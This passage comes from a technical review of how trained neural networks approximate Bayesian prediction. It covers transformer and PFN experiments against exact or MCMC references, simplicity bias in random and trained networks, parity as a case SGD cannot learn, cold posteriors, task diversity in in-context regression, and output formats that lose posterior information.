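*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that the networks' total loss differed from PTW's by around 0.01 nats over a sequence of 256 tosses, or about 0.00004 nats per toss. A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits. The review also covers the networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on variable-order Markov sources, the class for which CTW computes the exact mixture. Large transformers and LSTMs matched CTW's total loss, and their forecasts were almost identical to CTW's even on individual sequences.

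#### Codes, hidden states and regression

Agarwal and colleagues designed tasks with too many hypotheses to memorise. In one, a secret code pairs each of 20 input symbols with a different output symbol, so there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes. The sequence reveals the pairs one at a time. The exact forecast gives equal probability to every output not yet used, so after 15 pairs each of the five remaining outputs has probability 1/5. On 2,000 new codes, the entropy of a small transformer's forecasts differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average.

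Another task used hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state moves at random among five values and influences the symbols that appear. The average entropy error over 20 observations was only 0.000075 bits. However, every input began with a description of the model's probabilities, so the network had to track the hidden state but did not have to infer the model. The network matched the exact forecast less closely in linear regression with three unknown coefficients, where the divergence was 0.034 nats after six examples.

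Entropy is a weak basis for comparison because forecasts of 80% heads and 80% tails have the same entropy. The group therefore also reported the full KL divergence, which averaged about 0.0001 nats for the hidden Markov models. By a standard inequality, the average total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) should then be at most 0.0074, but the same table gives 0.018. If both figures cover the same predictions, one must be wrong, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, though it is probably small.

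The near-perfect result also depended on the set-up. When the group trained another transformer of almost the same size on the same hidden Markov task, to compare architectures, its error was 0.049 bits, about 650 times larger than before. An LSTM did well on the secret codes (0.009 bits) but poorly on the hidden Markov models (0.411 bits). A feed-forward network, which received the whole sequence at once and had neither memory nor attention, had an error of 1.85 bits on the codes. Agarwal and colleagues attribute these failures to the architectures, but they used one training procedure throughout, so some of the error could come from optimisation instead.

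#### Evidence spread across contexts

In many sources, what happens in one context gives information about others. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested whether transformers learn to use such connections. They first ran a simpler test of how much a narrower prior helps prediction. They trained one transformer on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with biases spread evenly from zero to one. Both then predicted 256 tosses of coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. The narrower prior reduced the exact Bayesian predictor's loss by 2.290 bits per sequence and the transformer's by 2.293, with a standard error of 0.015 for each.

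Their harder sources are Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one. In one family, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of symbols, and the two symbols evolve independently. A predictor that uses this independence has to learn two 8 × 8 tables of transition probabilities instead of one 64 × 64 table, which takes far fewer observations. Another family has 16 tokens and shuffles the assignment of tokens to pairs for every sequence, so the network has to infer the assignment from the sequence alone.

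The table gives the gap to the exact predictor in bits per prediction. Where there are two values, they come from separate training runs.

| Source | Two-layer transformer | Larger transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a fixed assignment, largest gap | 0.124 | 0.044 and 0.049 (four layers) |
| 64 tokens with separate transition probabilities, largest gap | 0.087 | 0.037 and 0.041 (four layers) |
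| Pairs with a shuffled assignment, after 1,024 tokens | 0.105 and 0.096 | 0.002 and 0.002 (eight layers, more training) |
| One of three families, not identified, after four tokens | 0.020 and 0.019 | 0.005 and 0.003 (four layers) |

The four-layer networks in the table were trained on the same number of sequences as the two-layer ones, so for those sources the improvement comes from the larger architecture. The eight-layer networks had both more layers and four times as many training sequences, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

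On the shuffled pairs, the small two-layer networks did about as well as an exact Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses ignore the pairing. Compared with a forecaster given the true transition probabilities, the networks lost an extra 0.143 and 0.134 bits per prediction, and this Bayesian predictor lost 0.124. An exact Bayesian predictor that takes the pairing into account lost 0.038. A network that is too small or has too little training can therefore miss a whole type of structure while still predicting reasonably well.

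### A PFN under a realistic prior

These tests use sources simple enough that the exact answer can be computed, but PFNs in practical use have far more complicated priors. TabICLv2, a PFN that predicts one column of a table from the others, trains on data from random causal graphs with 2 to 32 variables, some of which never appear in the table. No one can compute the exact posterior predictive for this prior. MCMC doesn't help because it requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, which has no formula because some variables are hidden.

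Until 2026, the evidence that PFNs match their targets came mainly from Müller and colleagues. Hülskamp and colleagues object that those experiments used few input variables and small contexts. The MCMC runs used as the reference predicted worse than the PFN, so they could not show how far the PFN was from the exact answer. Hülskamp and colleagues also believe that the code released with the experiments contains inconsistencies.

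For their own test, they kept TabICL's realistic generator for the input columns but replaced the rule that assigns labels with a simpler one. The new rule is a small random network that takes four inputs and outputs the probability of one of two labels. It has two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units, and each weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution. A hypothesis is now a setting of at most 369 weights, and its likelihood is easy to calculate. They also ran a version with independent, normally distributed inputs. For each version, they trained TabICLv2 networks from scratch on 3.2 million synthetic tables.

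For the reference, they ran 24 MCMC chains on every test task, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. They kept every tenth sampling step, so a reference forecast averages 24,000 sampled hypotheses. Adding chains beyond about 12 did not noticeably improve the forecasts. They used 512 test tasks for each size of labelling network, with contexts of 4 to 4,096 rows.

On average, the PFN came very close to the reference at all context sizes but remained slightly worse. The gap was most visible at context sizes that were rare in training. PFNs trained on table sizes spread evenly over the range did worse with small contexts, and PFNs trained mostly on small tables did worse with large ones. Scaling inputs beyond the usual training range also widened the gap.

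#### Where the error concentrates

The average divergence is small but very unevenly distributed across inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues calculated it for each input separately, using their largest PFN and either bell-curve or realistic inputs. With 64 examples in the context, the worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60–66% of the total divergence. With 1,024 or more, they accounted for over 80%. The divergence was spread more evenly across tasks, with the worst 10% contributing at most a third. So within an ordinary dataset, the PFN is nearly exact for most rows and noticeably wrong for a few, typically those near the boundary between the two labels.

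More context made the PFN less accurate relative to the reference. The researchers compared its divergence with that of a single MCMC chain, which indicates how much error to expect from sampling alone. The PFN's divergence was 1.7 times the chain's with 64 examples and 5.5 times with 4,096. For the PFN trained mostly on small tables, the ratios were 3 and 11. With 4,096 examples, more than a third of the first PFN's forecasts and two thirds of the second's lay outside the range spanned by all 24 chains.

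An ordinary calibration check would have missed this. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Both the PFN and the reference were almost perfectly calibrated from 64 examples onwards. A forecaster whose probabilities are too high on some inputs and too low on others can still be calibrated, because calibration is measured on averages over many inputs.

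The reference also has errors. Its chains disagree most near the boundary, where the PFN's divergence is also largest, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the difference at any single input there comes from the PFN. But the PFN's total error is several times the sampling error. In a regression version of the test, the reference deteriorated at the largest context sizes, and the PFN predicted better. At intermediate sizes, almost all of the gap came from tasks with little noise. A few examples nearly determine the answer in such tasks, and the PFN narrowed down the possibilities more slowly than the reference. Its central estimate was further from the truth, but its wider range compensated for this.

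#### Disagreement between separately trained networks

There is no reference for the full causal prior, but separately trained networks can be checked against each other. If two give different forecasts for the same input, at least one is not exact. Hülskamp and colleagues trained groups of four PFNs with the same architecture and optimiser settings but different random seeds and synthetic data. They varied the number of distinct training datasets but kept the number of training steps fixed.

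Their measure of estimation error fell roughly in proportion to 1/M, as the theory predicts, dropping 30- to 50-fold over the range they tested. Disagreement, measured by how often two networks chose different labels as the most probable, fell quickly at first and then levelled off at around 10,000 datasets. Beyond that point, it fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for small TabICLv2 networks, and from 6.7% to 3.7% for a simpler PFN called nanoTabPFN. These figures are for real datasets, where a mismatch with the prior could also cause disagreement, but synthetic data drawn from the prior showed the same pattern. On the synthetic data, increasing the network's size from 1.5 million to 9 million weights reduced disagreement only from 9.4% to 8.2%.

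Two networks can choose different labels 8 or 9% of the time even when their forecasts are close, because they disagree whenever one puts a label at 51% and the other at 49%. On the synthetic data, the average divergence between each network's forecast and the group's mean forecast was only about 0.014 to 0.016 nats. Like the error against the MCMC reference, the differences were concentrated on a small share of inputs, and confident forecasts contributed little. Hülskamp and colleagues think these inputs are probably rare under the prior. If so, they hardly affect the training loss, and more data of the same kind would not correct the differences. They consider this explanation plausible but did not measure it directly.

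Since estimation error had nearly vanished, the remaining disagreement must come mostly from optimisation, perhaps combined with approximation error. Averaging the networks' forecasts removes the part of the error that differs between them but leaves any error they share, and agreement between networks is no evidence that the shared error is small. Measuring the shared error requires a reference like the 24 chains, and nobody has one for the causal priors used in practice.

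## What serves as the prior in a trained network

A network trained on ten-toss sequences from the box of three coins is given the prior only through those examples. The training loss does not cover an eleventh toss, so it can be the same for a function that keeps applying Bayes' rule there and one that always outputs 0.5 there. Which function SGD finds depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the details of training. Together these give the network an inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others that does not come from the data.

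A trained network's prior comes from both the training prior and the network's inductive bias. The training prior determines which tasks the examples come from and how often each task appears. The inductive bias determines which function the network learns when several fit those examples equally well. In some experiments, the network learns the function its inductive bias favours even when another has a slightly lower training loss.

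An explicit mixture stores its prior as a list of weights, which we can read and edit directly, unlike either of these sources. The designer of a PFN can read the program that draws the training tasks, but the trained network contains no copy of it. If we learn after training that the three coins are not equally common, we can rescale the explicit mixture's weights, but to correct the network we have to generate new sequences and retrain it.

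The inductive bias is even harder to inspect. It is a tendency of the training procedure, so measuring how strongly it favours a function means training many times and counting how often that function results. This is impractical for a function that appears once in 10²⁰ runs. A designer can change the architecture or the optimiser, but cannot directly set the probability of a chosen function.

### Random weights and simple functions

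An untrained network with random weights computes some function, so any rule for drawing the weights defines a prior over functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this prior for a very small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. A function here is a list of outputs for the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions (about 3 × 10³⁸), and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function came up.

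Some functions came up very often, whereas almost none would have come up twice if all functions were equally probable. The frequencies fitted a formula in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7 r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. Under this formula, the most common function would appear about once in 89 draws, and the rarest would be about 39 orders of magnitude less probable. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can measure only about ten orders of magnitude. The frequent functions were all simple, meaning that their lists of 128 outputs compressed well.

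Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of the function f, the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The bound rests on a coding argument. Anyone who knows the architecture and the rule for drawing weights could, in principle, compute the probability of every function and assign shorter codes to the more probable ones. A function with probability P then needs a code of about log₂(1/P) bits, so a function without a short description cannot be probable.

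The bound is only an upper limit and would also hold if every function were equally rare, so the existence of a strong bias is an experimental finding. Not all networks have this bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that it disappears in the fully chaotic limit, where nearly identical inputs lead to unrelated outputs, and proves that the prior over functions is then uniform. Training can add another preference. Many training procedures penalise large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising weight size is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity.

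### Does SGD sample from the posterior?

A bias in untrained networks explains little about trained networks unless it persists through training. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares training a network with SGD to drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only the networks that label every training example correctly. The second method amounts to exact Bayesian inference with the distribution of random weights as the prior. It is far too slow to run, so the paper approximates it with a Gaussian process that describes the outputs of infinitely wide random networks.

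In the main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits. The training set had 10,000 images and the test set had 100. The researchers treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to all 100 test images. By this definition, 2¹⁰⁰ functions (about 10³⁰) fit the training data. They trained a million networks from different random starting weights, stopping each one as soon as it made no errors on the training set, and drew a million functions from the Gaussian process.

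The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The 913 functions found in both samples made up 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. SGD's networks made slightly more test errors on average, 1.88% against 1.61%. The two methods' probabilities were also correlated for other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for an LSTM on film reviews.

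Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of the inductive bias and that SGD makes only second-order adjustments. Their data fit this conclusion, but the test is coarser than the number of functions suggests. Errors on different test images were roughly independent, and some images were much harder than others. Much of the agreement between SGD and Bayesian inference could therefore come from both misclassifying the same few hard images. The study also used only easy binary classification tasks, and the Bayesian results were themselves approximate.

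Later work supports a weaker claim. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that training real networks probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior. Within a single low-loss region, SGD concentrates the weights along steep directions in a way that the posterior does not. They find it more plausible that SGD lands in each region roughly in proportion to the region's share of the prior.

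To test this, they estimated the volume of weight space in which networks behave almost identically to a given trained network. They trained one image classifier normally and another with an extra term that rewarded poor performance on a held-out set of images. Both fitted the training data well, but the second generalised worse and had the smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts. The volumes are tiny. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they put the probability that random starting weights would behave like the trained model at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. The basic estimator usually gives values that are far too low, and they do not know how accurate their improved version is, so the comparison between networks is better evidence than any single value.

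### Functions that SGD does not find

SGD and Bayesian inference can disagree completely, even about functions with very short descriptions. The standard example is parity. Suppose each input is a random string of 60 bits, and the label is 1 if a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. There are 2⁶⁰ possible subsets. Two different parities give the same label on exactly half of all inputs, so each example rules out any given wrong subset with probability one half. After 70 examples, the chance that any wrong subset still fits is below 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻⁷⁰, or about 0.1%, so a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over the subsets would almost certainly have identified the correct one.

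A network trained from scratch by SGD has difficulty learning a parity because the gradient barely depends on which parity is the target. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the loss is squared error, the target affects each component of the gradient only through the average, over inputs, of the label times the derivative of the network's output. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of these averages, summed over all 2⁶⁰ possible targets, cannot exceed the mean square of the derivative. The part of the gradient that depends on the target is therefore typically about 2⁻³⁰, or a billionth, of the derivative's usual size, and distinguishing it from sampling noise would require averaging over some 10¹⁸ examples. Parities of smaller subsets are easier to learn because there are fewer possible targets.

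The data contain the information, and a computer can extract it in a fraction of a second by solving a system of linear equations. The network's prior also allows the right answer. A network with a few thousand weights can compute any parity of 60 bits, and if each weight needs about ten bits of precision, random weights would compute the right one with probability roughly 2^−n, where n is in the tens of thousands. A mixture's excess loss is at most log(1/w), so exact Bayesian inference over the same network's weights would lose at most tens of thousands of bits in total before predicting almost perfectly. SGD and the Bayesian posterior therefore differ here even though the architecture, prior and data are the same.

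Pseudorandom functions limit other learning methods as well as SGD. Such a function uses a short secret key, say 128 bits, to turn inputs into outputs that no feasible computation can distinguish from random ones. A Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and would need little more than 128 one-bit outputs to identify the correct key. If these functions are secure, as cryptographers assume, no practical learner can do better than chance, whether it is a network or an approximate explicit method. The exact mixture would predict the 200th output with near certainty, while the best feasible forecast would still be 50%, so the amortisation gap would be one bit.

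### Cold posteriors

Parity and pseudorandom functions are extreme cases. Evidence about ordinary tasks comes from Bayesian neural networks, in which each hypothesis is a setting of the weights. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) sampled the posteriors of such networks carefully by MCMC. The averaged forecasts were systematically worse than those of a single network trained by SGD. They improved when the researchers raised the posterior to the power 1/T, with a "temperature" T well below 1, and rescaled it.

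Cooling makes a posterior more confident than the evidence justifies. After one head, the posterior weights of the three coins are 0.067, 0.333 and 0.600. At T = ½ they become 0.009, 0.234 and 0.757, the same weights that two heads would give. Counting the data twice should not improve Bayesian inference, so the result suggested that something was wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

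*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) disputes the finding. It tested the same two tasks, classifying small photographs and judging film reviews, with a sampler that needs more computation. At T = 1, the Bayesian networks predicted better than SGD and better than ensembles of separately trained networks (50 networks for the film reviews). The paper attributes the cold posterior effect mainly to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The effect did not appear in its experiments without augmentation. Altered copies are not independent observations, so a standard likelihood does not count them correctly.

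Augmentation is probably not the only cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) found that each of these three factors can produce the effect on its own. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect occurs only when the Bayesian network underfits. In all of these explanations, the cold posterior effect comes from a mismatch between the stated model and the data, so it is weak evidence that SGD has a better inductive bias than Bayesian inference.

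SGD may instead resemble a tempered posterior, meaning one with a temperature other than 1. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. It finds that, with reasonable settings, SGD's local steady state is effectively a tempered posterior restricted by which regions of the weights SGD can reach. This restriction allows for cases such as parity, where good weights exist but SGD doesn't reach them.

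### Deep learning as cheap Solomonoff induction

Because of simplicity bias, some alignment researchers describe deep learning as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, the ideal mixture over all computer programs. Their argument starts from programs of a fixed length, say 1,000 bits. If a function needs only 100 of those bits, the other 900 can take any value, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs compute it, which is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total. Only 2⁻²⁰⁰ of all programs compute a function that needs 200 bits. A uniform prior over programs therefore gives simpler functions exponentially more probability. Network weights play the role of the program, and a simple function leaves more of them free to vary. If SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to the volume of weights that produce them, it approximates the Solomonoff posterior with a tiny fraction of the compute.

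Critics accept that a simplicity bias exists but doubt the last step. SGD changes the weights in small steps, so it can reach a solution only if a path of gradual improvements leads there from the starting weights. The simplest solution may have no such path, as with parity, and the network then finds a more complicated solution or none. They also see little direct evidence that exact Bayesian inference over network weights would generalise as well as SGD does, because practical samplers move locally too. And a network that computes its answer in one pass resembles a circuit more than a program. A short program that runs for a very long time might need an enormous circuit to do the same computation.

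Defenders reply that the analogy is a first approximation, and that a system built by local search can acquire non-local methods of reasoning, much as people solve problems that evolution could not. For example, a network that had learned to solve linear equations could work out a parity from examples in its input. This is plausible, but a trained network's abilities do not show that SGD itself samples like a Solomonoff inductor. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects more generally that every learning method, including deep learning, must rest on restrictive assumptions, so researchers should identify those assumptions instead of hoping for a universal prior.

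### Simplicity from the training loss

A network trained to predict in context can favour simple explanations for another reason, which has to do with its loss. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, point out that the summed log loss over a sequence equals the length of a compressed file. To compress a dataset this way, one fits a model to the first i items, uses it to encode item i + 1, and repeats. The total length is

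L = Σ −log₂ p(item i + 1 | first i items)

A learner that fits elaborate models to a few points will predict the next point badly, which adds large errors early in the sum. Minimising the total therefore penalises both poor fit and needless complexity.

As a control, the group trained networks to reproduce labels already in the context instead of predicting new ones. These networks overfitted when the context was short, for example by fitting high-degree polynomials to noisy data from a cubic curve, but did as well as the networks trained to predict new labels when it was long. The networks trained to predict new labels also predicted better from few examples than a separate small network fitted to each dataset by SGD. The separate network did equally well with many examples, and it did better on a hard code-breaking task because the network learning in context underfitted.

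Simplicity here depends on the training tasks. The Bayesian mixture over those tasks minimises the expected value of this loss, so an ideal network would treat a pattern as simple if the training prior made it probable. A network trained only on jagged functions would learn to predict jagged functions.

### Few training tasks and many

Training on a limited number of tasks can put the two sources of the prior in conflict. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) did this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. A task is a set of eight coefficients, and each label is the sum of eight inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus noise. They drew M sets of coefficients from a normal distribution and trained a transformer only on those M tasks, using sequences of 16 examples with new inputs and noise each time.

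Two exact answers are available for comparison. The Bayesian mixture over the M training tasks has the lowest possible training loss. Ridge regression is the exact Bayesian answer when the coefficients can take any values, with probabilities given by the bell curve. It estimates them as

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X contains the inputs seen so far, y their labels, I the identity matrix and σ² the variance of the noise. Ridge regression needs no list of tasks, whereas the mixture has to store all M.

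With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the mixture and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved away from the mixture and towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences from the same tasks moved its predictions away from ridge regression when there were up to 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), and closer to it when there were 2¹⁵ or more. Beyond this threshold, the network solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression, although its training loss was higher than the mixture's.

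The network has an amortisation gap by the definition used so far, because its predictions differ from the exact answer under its training prior. The gap makes its predictions worse on the training tasks but better on new ones, because the mixture, unlike ridge regression, gives every new task zero probability. An explicit mixture would follow the narrow prior exactly unless its designer had included the wider one.

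Imprecise memory doesn't fully explain the result. Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the mixture with a narrow distribution of similar tasks, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks, and the network still did better than this mixture. Training a smaller network four times as long also didn't move its threshold. Penalising large weights more heavily lowered the threshold, while adding layers to the smaller network raised it. Both effects would be expected if the network learns ridge regression because it is simpler than storing thousands of tasks.

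#### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this explanation into a formula. One of their tasks resembles the box of coins. There are D urns, each with its own proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts successive draws from one urn. A memorising predictor is the mixture over the D urns. A generalising predictor allows any proportions and needs only a count of each type, like the (h + 1)/(t + 2) rule for coins. The group modelled the network's forecast as a weighted average of the two, with these log-odds in favour of memorising:

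η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training and ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data each needs. The first term grows with training, while the second is a penalty that stays constant during training but is larger when there are more urns to store. The model therefore predicts that a network will generalise early in training and may memorise later, after a delay that grows faster than the number of tasks.

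With only three fitted parameters, α, β and γ, the model predicted the outputs of transformers across many training lengths and numbers of tasks, including combinations left out of the fit. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. This is strong evidence for a trade-off between loss and some measure of complexity. It is weaker evidence for the particular measure used, whose link to what a transformer can easily implement is an assumption. The model also covers only two predictors, and only sequences from the training tasks.

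With many tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the network still drifted slowly towards memorising in the urn task, whereas Raventós's group saw it keep approaching ridge regression. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results, with two thresholds in the number of tasks. Below the first, the network memorises before it can generalise. Above it, the general solution forms first because memorising takes longer with more tasks, but the network can still end up memorising. The second threshold is probably the limit of the network's capacity, beyond which it cannot encode and retrieve all the tasks separately however long it trains. The simplified model in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), which can be solved mathematically, behaves similarly. Its training loss always falls, but its loss on new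 tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100.

Whether to call the generalising network Bayesian depends partly on which tasks the prior is taken to cover. Raventós's group called it "non-Bayesian" because it is not Bayesian with respect to its training tasks. It is, however, close to Bayesian with respect to the wider family of tasks, and Wurgaft's group argues that choosing this family is rational for a learner that starts with a preference for simple predictors.

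### Narrow and broad ranges of tasks

PFN designers can draw a new task for every training dataset, but those tasks may all come from a limited range. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, using regression in ten dimensions. They treated each set of coefficients as a unit vector, which is a point on a sphere, and trained transformers only on vectors within a certain angle of a fixed direction. An angle of 180° covers the whole sphere.

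Networks trained only on angles below about 120° did well inside the training range and worse outside it. Networks whose training range extended past about 120° did about equally well on all angles, including on arrows pointing almost directly away from the centre of the range. With noisy labels, the transition moved to about 135°. The number of layers made no difference.

Exact Bayesian inference under the training prior cannot do this, because the prior gives arrows outside the range zero probability and no data can raise it. If the range is 120° and the true arrow is at 175°, the exact posterior can at best concentrate on the nearest permitted arrow, 55° away. Its mean squared error is about 0.85. Predicting zero every time would give an error of 1, whereas the network's error was close to zero.

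In ten dimensions, a range of 120° includes about 94% of the sphere's surface, so training leaves out little of it. But the transition stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where that range includes only 75%, so coverage alone does not explain it. Given only a few examples, networks trained on narrower ranges predicted tasks inside their range better than ordinary least squares, the standard method that assumes nothing about the coefficients. Networks trained on broader ranges lost most of this advantage. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior, if any, would reproduce these networks' predictions outside their training range.

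## What posterior information is lost and what survives

A prediction contains much less information than the posterior behind it, which is one reason it is hard to say which prior a network's predictions imply. An amortised network can lose parts of the posterior because its output averages all hypotheses into one forecast, because training hardly rewards accuracy about improbable hypotheses, or because its output format or size is too limited to express the posterior. Researchers can still recover much of what a single forecast leaves out, either from a series of forecasts or from the network's internal activity.

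### Equal predictions from different beliefs

Suppose one forecaster thinks a coin's probability of landing heads is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and another is certain that the coin is fair. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. If it lands heads, the first forecaster raises the probability of heads on the following toss to 0.82, while the second keeps it at 0.5.

| Event | Split between 0.1 and 0.9 | Certain of 0.5 |
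|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads on both of the next two tosses | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| One head and one tail, in either order | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Heads, once one head has come up | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The difference matters if the forecasters can pay for a trial toss before betting. The first should pay for it, because one toss raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%, while the second would learn nothing from it.

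Joint predictions, which cover several tosses at once, contain more information about the posterior. The probability of k heads in a row is the average of the k-th power of the coin's bias, weighted by the posterior. The probability of one head is therefore the posterior's mean, and subtracting its square from the probability of two heads gives the variance, which is 0.41 − 0.5² = 0.16 for the split belief and zero for the certain one. The probabilities for all k together determine the posterior exactly, but the first few may not. A belief with weights of 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32 on biases of 0, 0.5 and 1 gives the same probability as the split belief to every sequence of up to three tosses. The two first differ at four tosses, where the probability of four heads is 0.3425 under the three-bias belief and 0.3281 under the split belief.

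If the possible biases are known, fewer predictions are enough. For the box of three coins, the probabilities of one head and of two heads in a row determine all three weights. But this calculation magnifies errors. After one head and one tail, an error of 0.01 in the network's probability of two more heads would shift the inferred weight of the fair coin by 0.06. If the coins' biases were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the same error would shift it by 1, the entire range of possible weights.

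Some posterior information cannot be recovered from any prediction. An explicit mixture can keep separate weights for two fair coins from different mints, but forecasts of tosses are the same whichever coin is used.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example from linear regression with two unknown coefficients. The only data point has inputs (1, 1) and label 1. The first prior on the coefficients is a bell curve, and the second favours coefficients close to zero. Both posteriors have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5), but under the second prior one coefficient is probably large and the other small. For a new input of (1, −1), the first posterior predicts a single cluster of labels around zero, and the second predicts two clusters, one on each side of zero. The average prediction is zero in both cases. Raventós's group compared networks with exact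 methods by their average predictions, which cannot distinguish posteriors like these.

### Hypotheses too rare to affect the loss

Suppose that one box in a million contains a two-headed coin instead of the usual three, and that a network trains on sequences of 200 tosses. An exact mixture gives the two-headed coin an initial weight of one in a million. If every toss lands heads, the two-headed coin overtakes the 0.9 coin at the 121st toss, and its weight is over 99.9% after 200.

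Training gives the network very little reason to learn this. Let ν be the mixture over the ordinary coins, μ the two-headed coin and ε its prior probability, so that the full mixture is ξ = (1 − ε)ν + εμ. A predictor that ignores the two-headed coin has an excess expected loss of

KL(ξ ‖ ν) ≤ ε KL(μ ‖ ν)

The divergence on the right is the log loss of ν on 200 heads, which is 32 bits. Ignoring the two-headed coin therefore raises the expected loss by at most 0.00003 bits per sequence, out of a total of about 130 bits. On average, one in a million training sequences would come from such a coin.

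A network that outputs the posterior itself has the same problem. If it gave the two-headed coin a prior weight of one in a billion instead of one in a million, its average loss would rise by less than 0.00001 bits. Average loss is a reasonable measure for someone who only wants good forecasts on ordinary boxes, but a poor one for someone who needs to know whether the coin has two heads.

### Output formats that cannot express the posterior

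A posterior network's output has a fixed format, often a bell curve with a mean and a spread for each unknown quantity. No bell curve can represent the split belief about the coin, so the output depends on how the network was trained. If training scores the probability given to the true bias, the best bell curve is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. This makes a fair coin the most plausible, even though the exact posterior rules it out. The variational autoencoder's objective only lightly penalises leaving out a possibility, so it favours a narrow curve around one of the two coins.

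*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) compared these choices and also tested normalising flows, networks that turn a bell curve into more complicated shapes. In one task, the network had to infer the centres of two clusters from five-dimensional data. In another, it had to infer the weights of a small nonlinear regression network. The table shows the prediction errors for transformers (lower is better).

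| Method | Cluster centres | Nonlinear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters, no inference | 5.00 | 65.94 |
| Bell curve, scored on the true parameters | 2.50 | 49.68 |
| Flow, scored on the true parameters | 0.62 | 16.11 |
| Bell curve, autoencoder's objective | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Flow, autoencoder's objective | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| MCMC run separately on each dataset | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The bell curve scored on the true parameters probably does badly because the cluster labels are arbitrary. Swapping the labels in any solution gives an equally good one, and a bell curve that covers the two solutions puts both cluster centres near the midpoint between the clusters. The regression network has many such symmetries, since swapping its hidden units doesn't change its output. Averaging two good solutions is harmless for a coin's bias, because the forecast is the average bias, but it can produce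 a very bad set of network weights.

A bell curve trained on the autoencoder's objective can avoid this by fitting one solution and leaving out the others. The omission does not harm prediction if the other solutions are only relabelled copies. If they are real alternatives, the network has lost part of the posterior but may still predict almost as well as MCMC, so a low prediction error is weak evidence that a posterior is complete.

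Designers can also choose a format that fits the problem. Kucharský and Bürkner (2025), in *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models*, consider data in which each observation comes from one of several processes. With 100 observations and three processes, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible assignments, far too many to list. Instead, a flow generates plausible parameters for the processes, and a second network gives the probability that each observation came from each process, given those parameters. Together the two networks describe a joint posterior over parameters and assignments, which a bell curve could not represent.

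### Limited capacity and human judgement

A network can also be too small to compute the right answer, even if its format could express it. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, use this to explain why people give too little weight to prior probabilities in some experiments and to the evidence in others.

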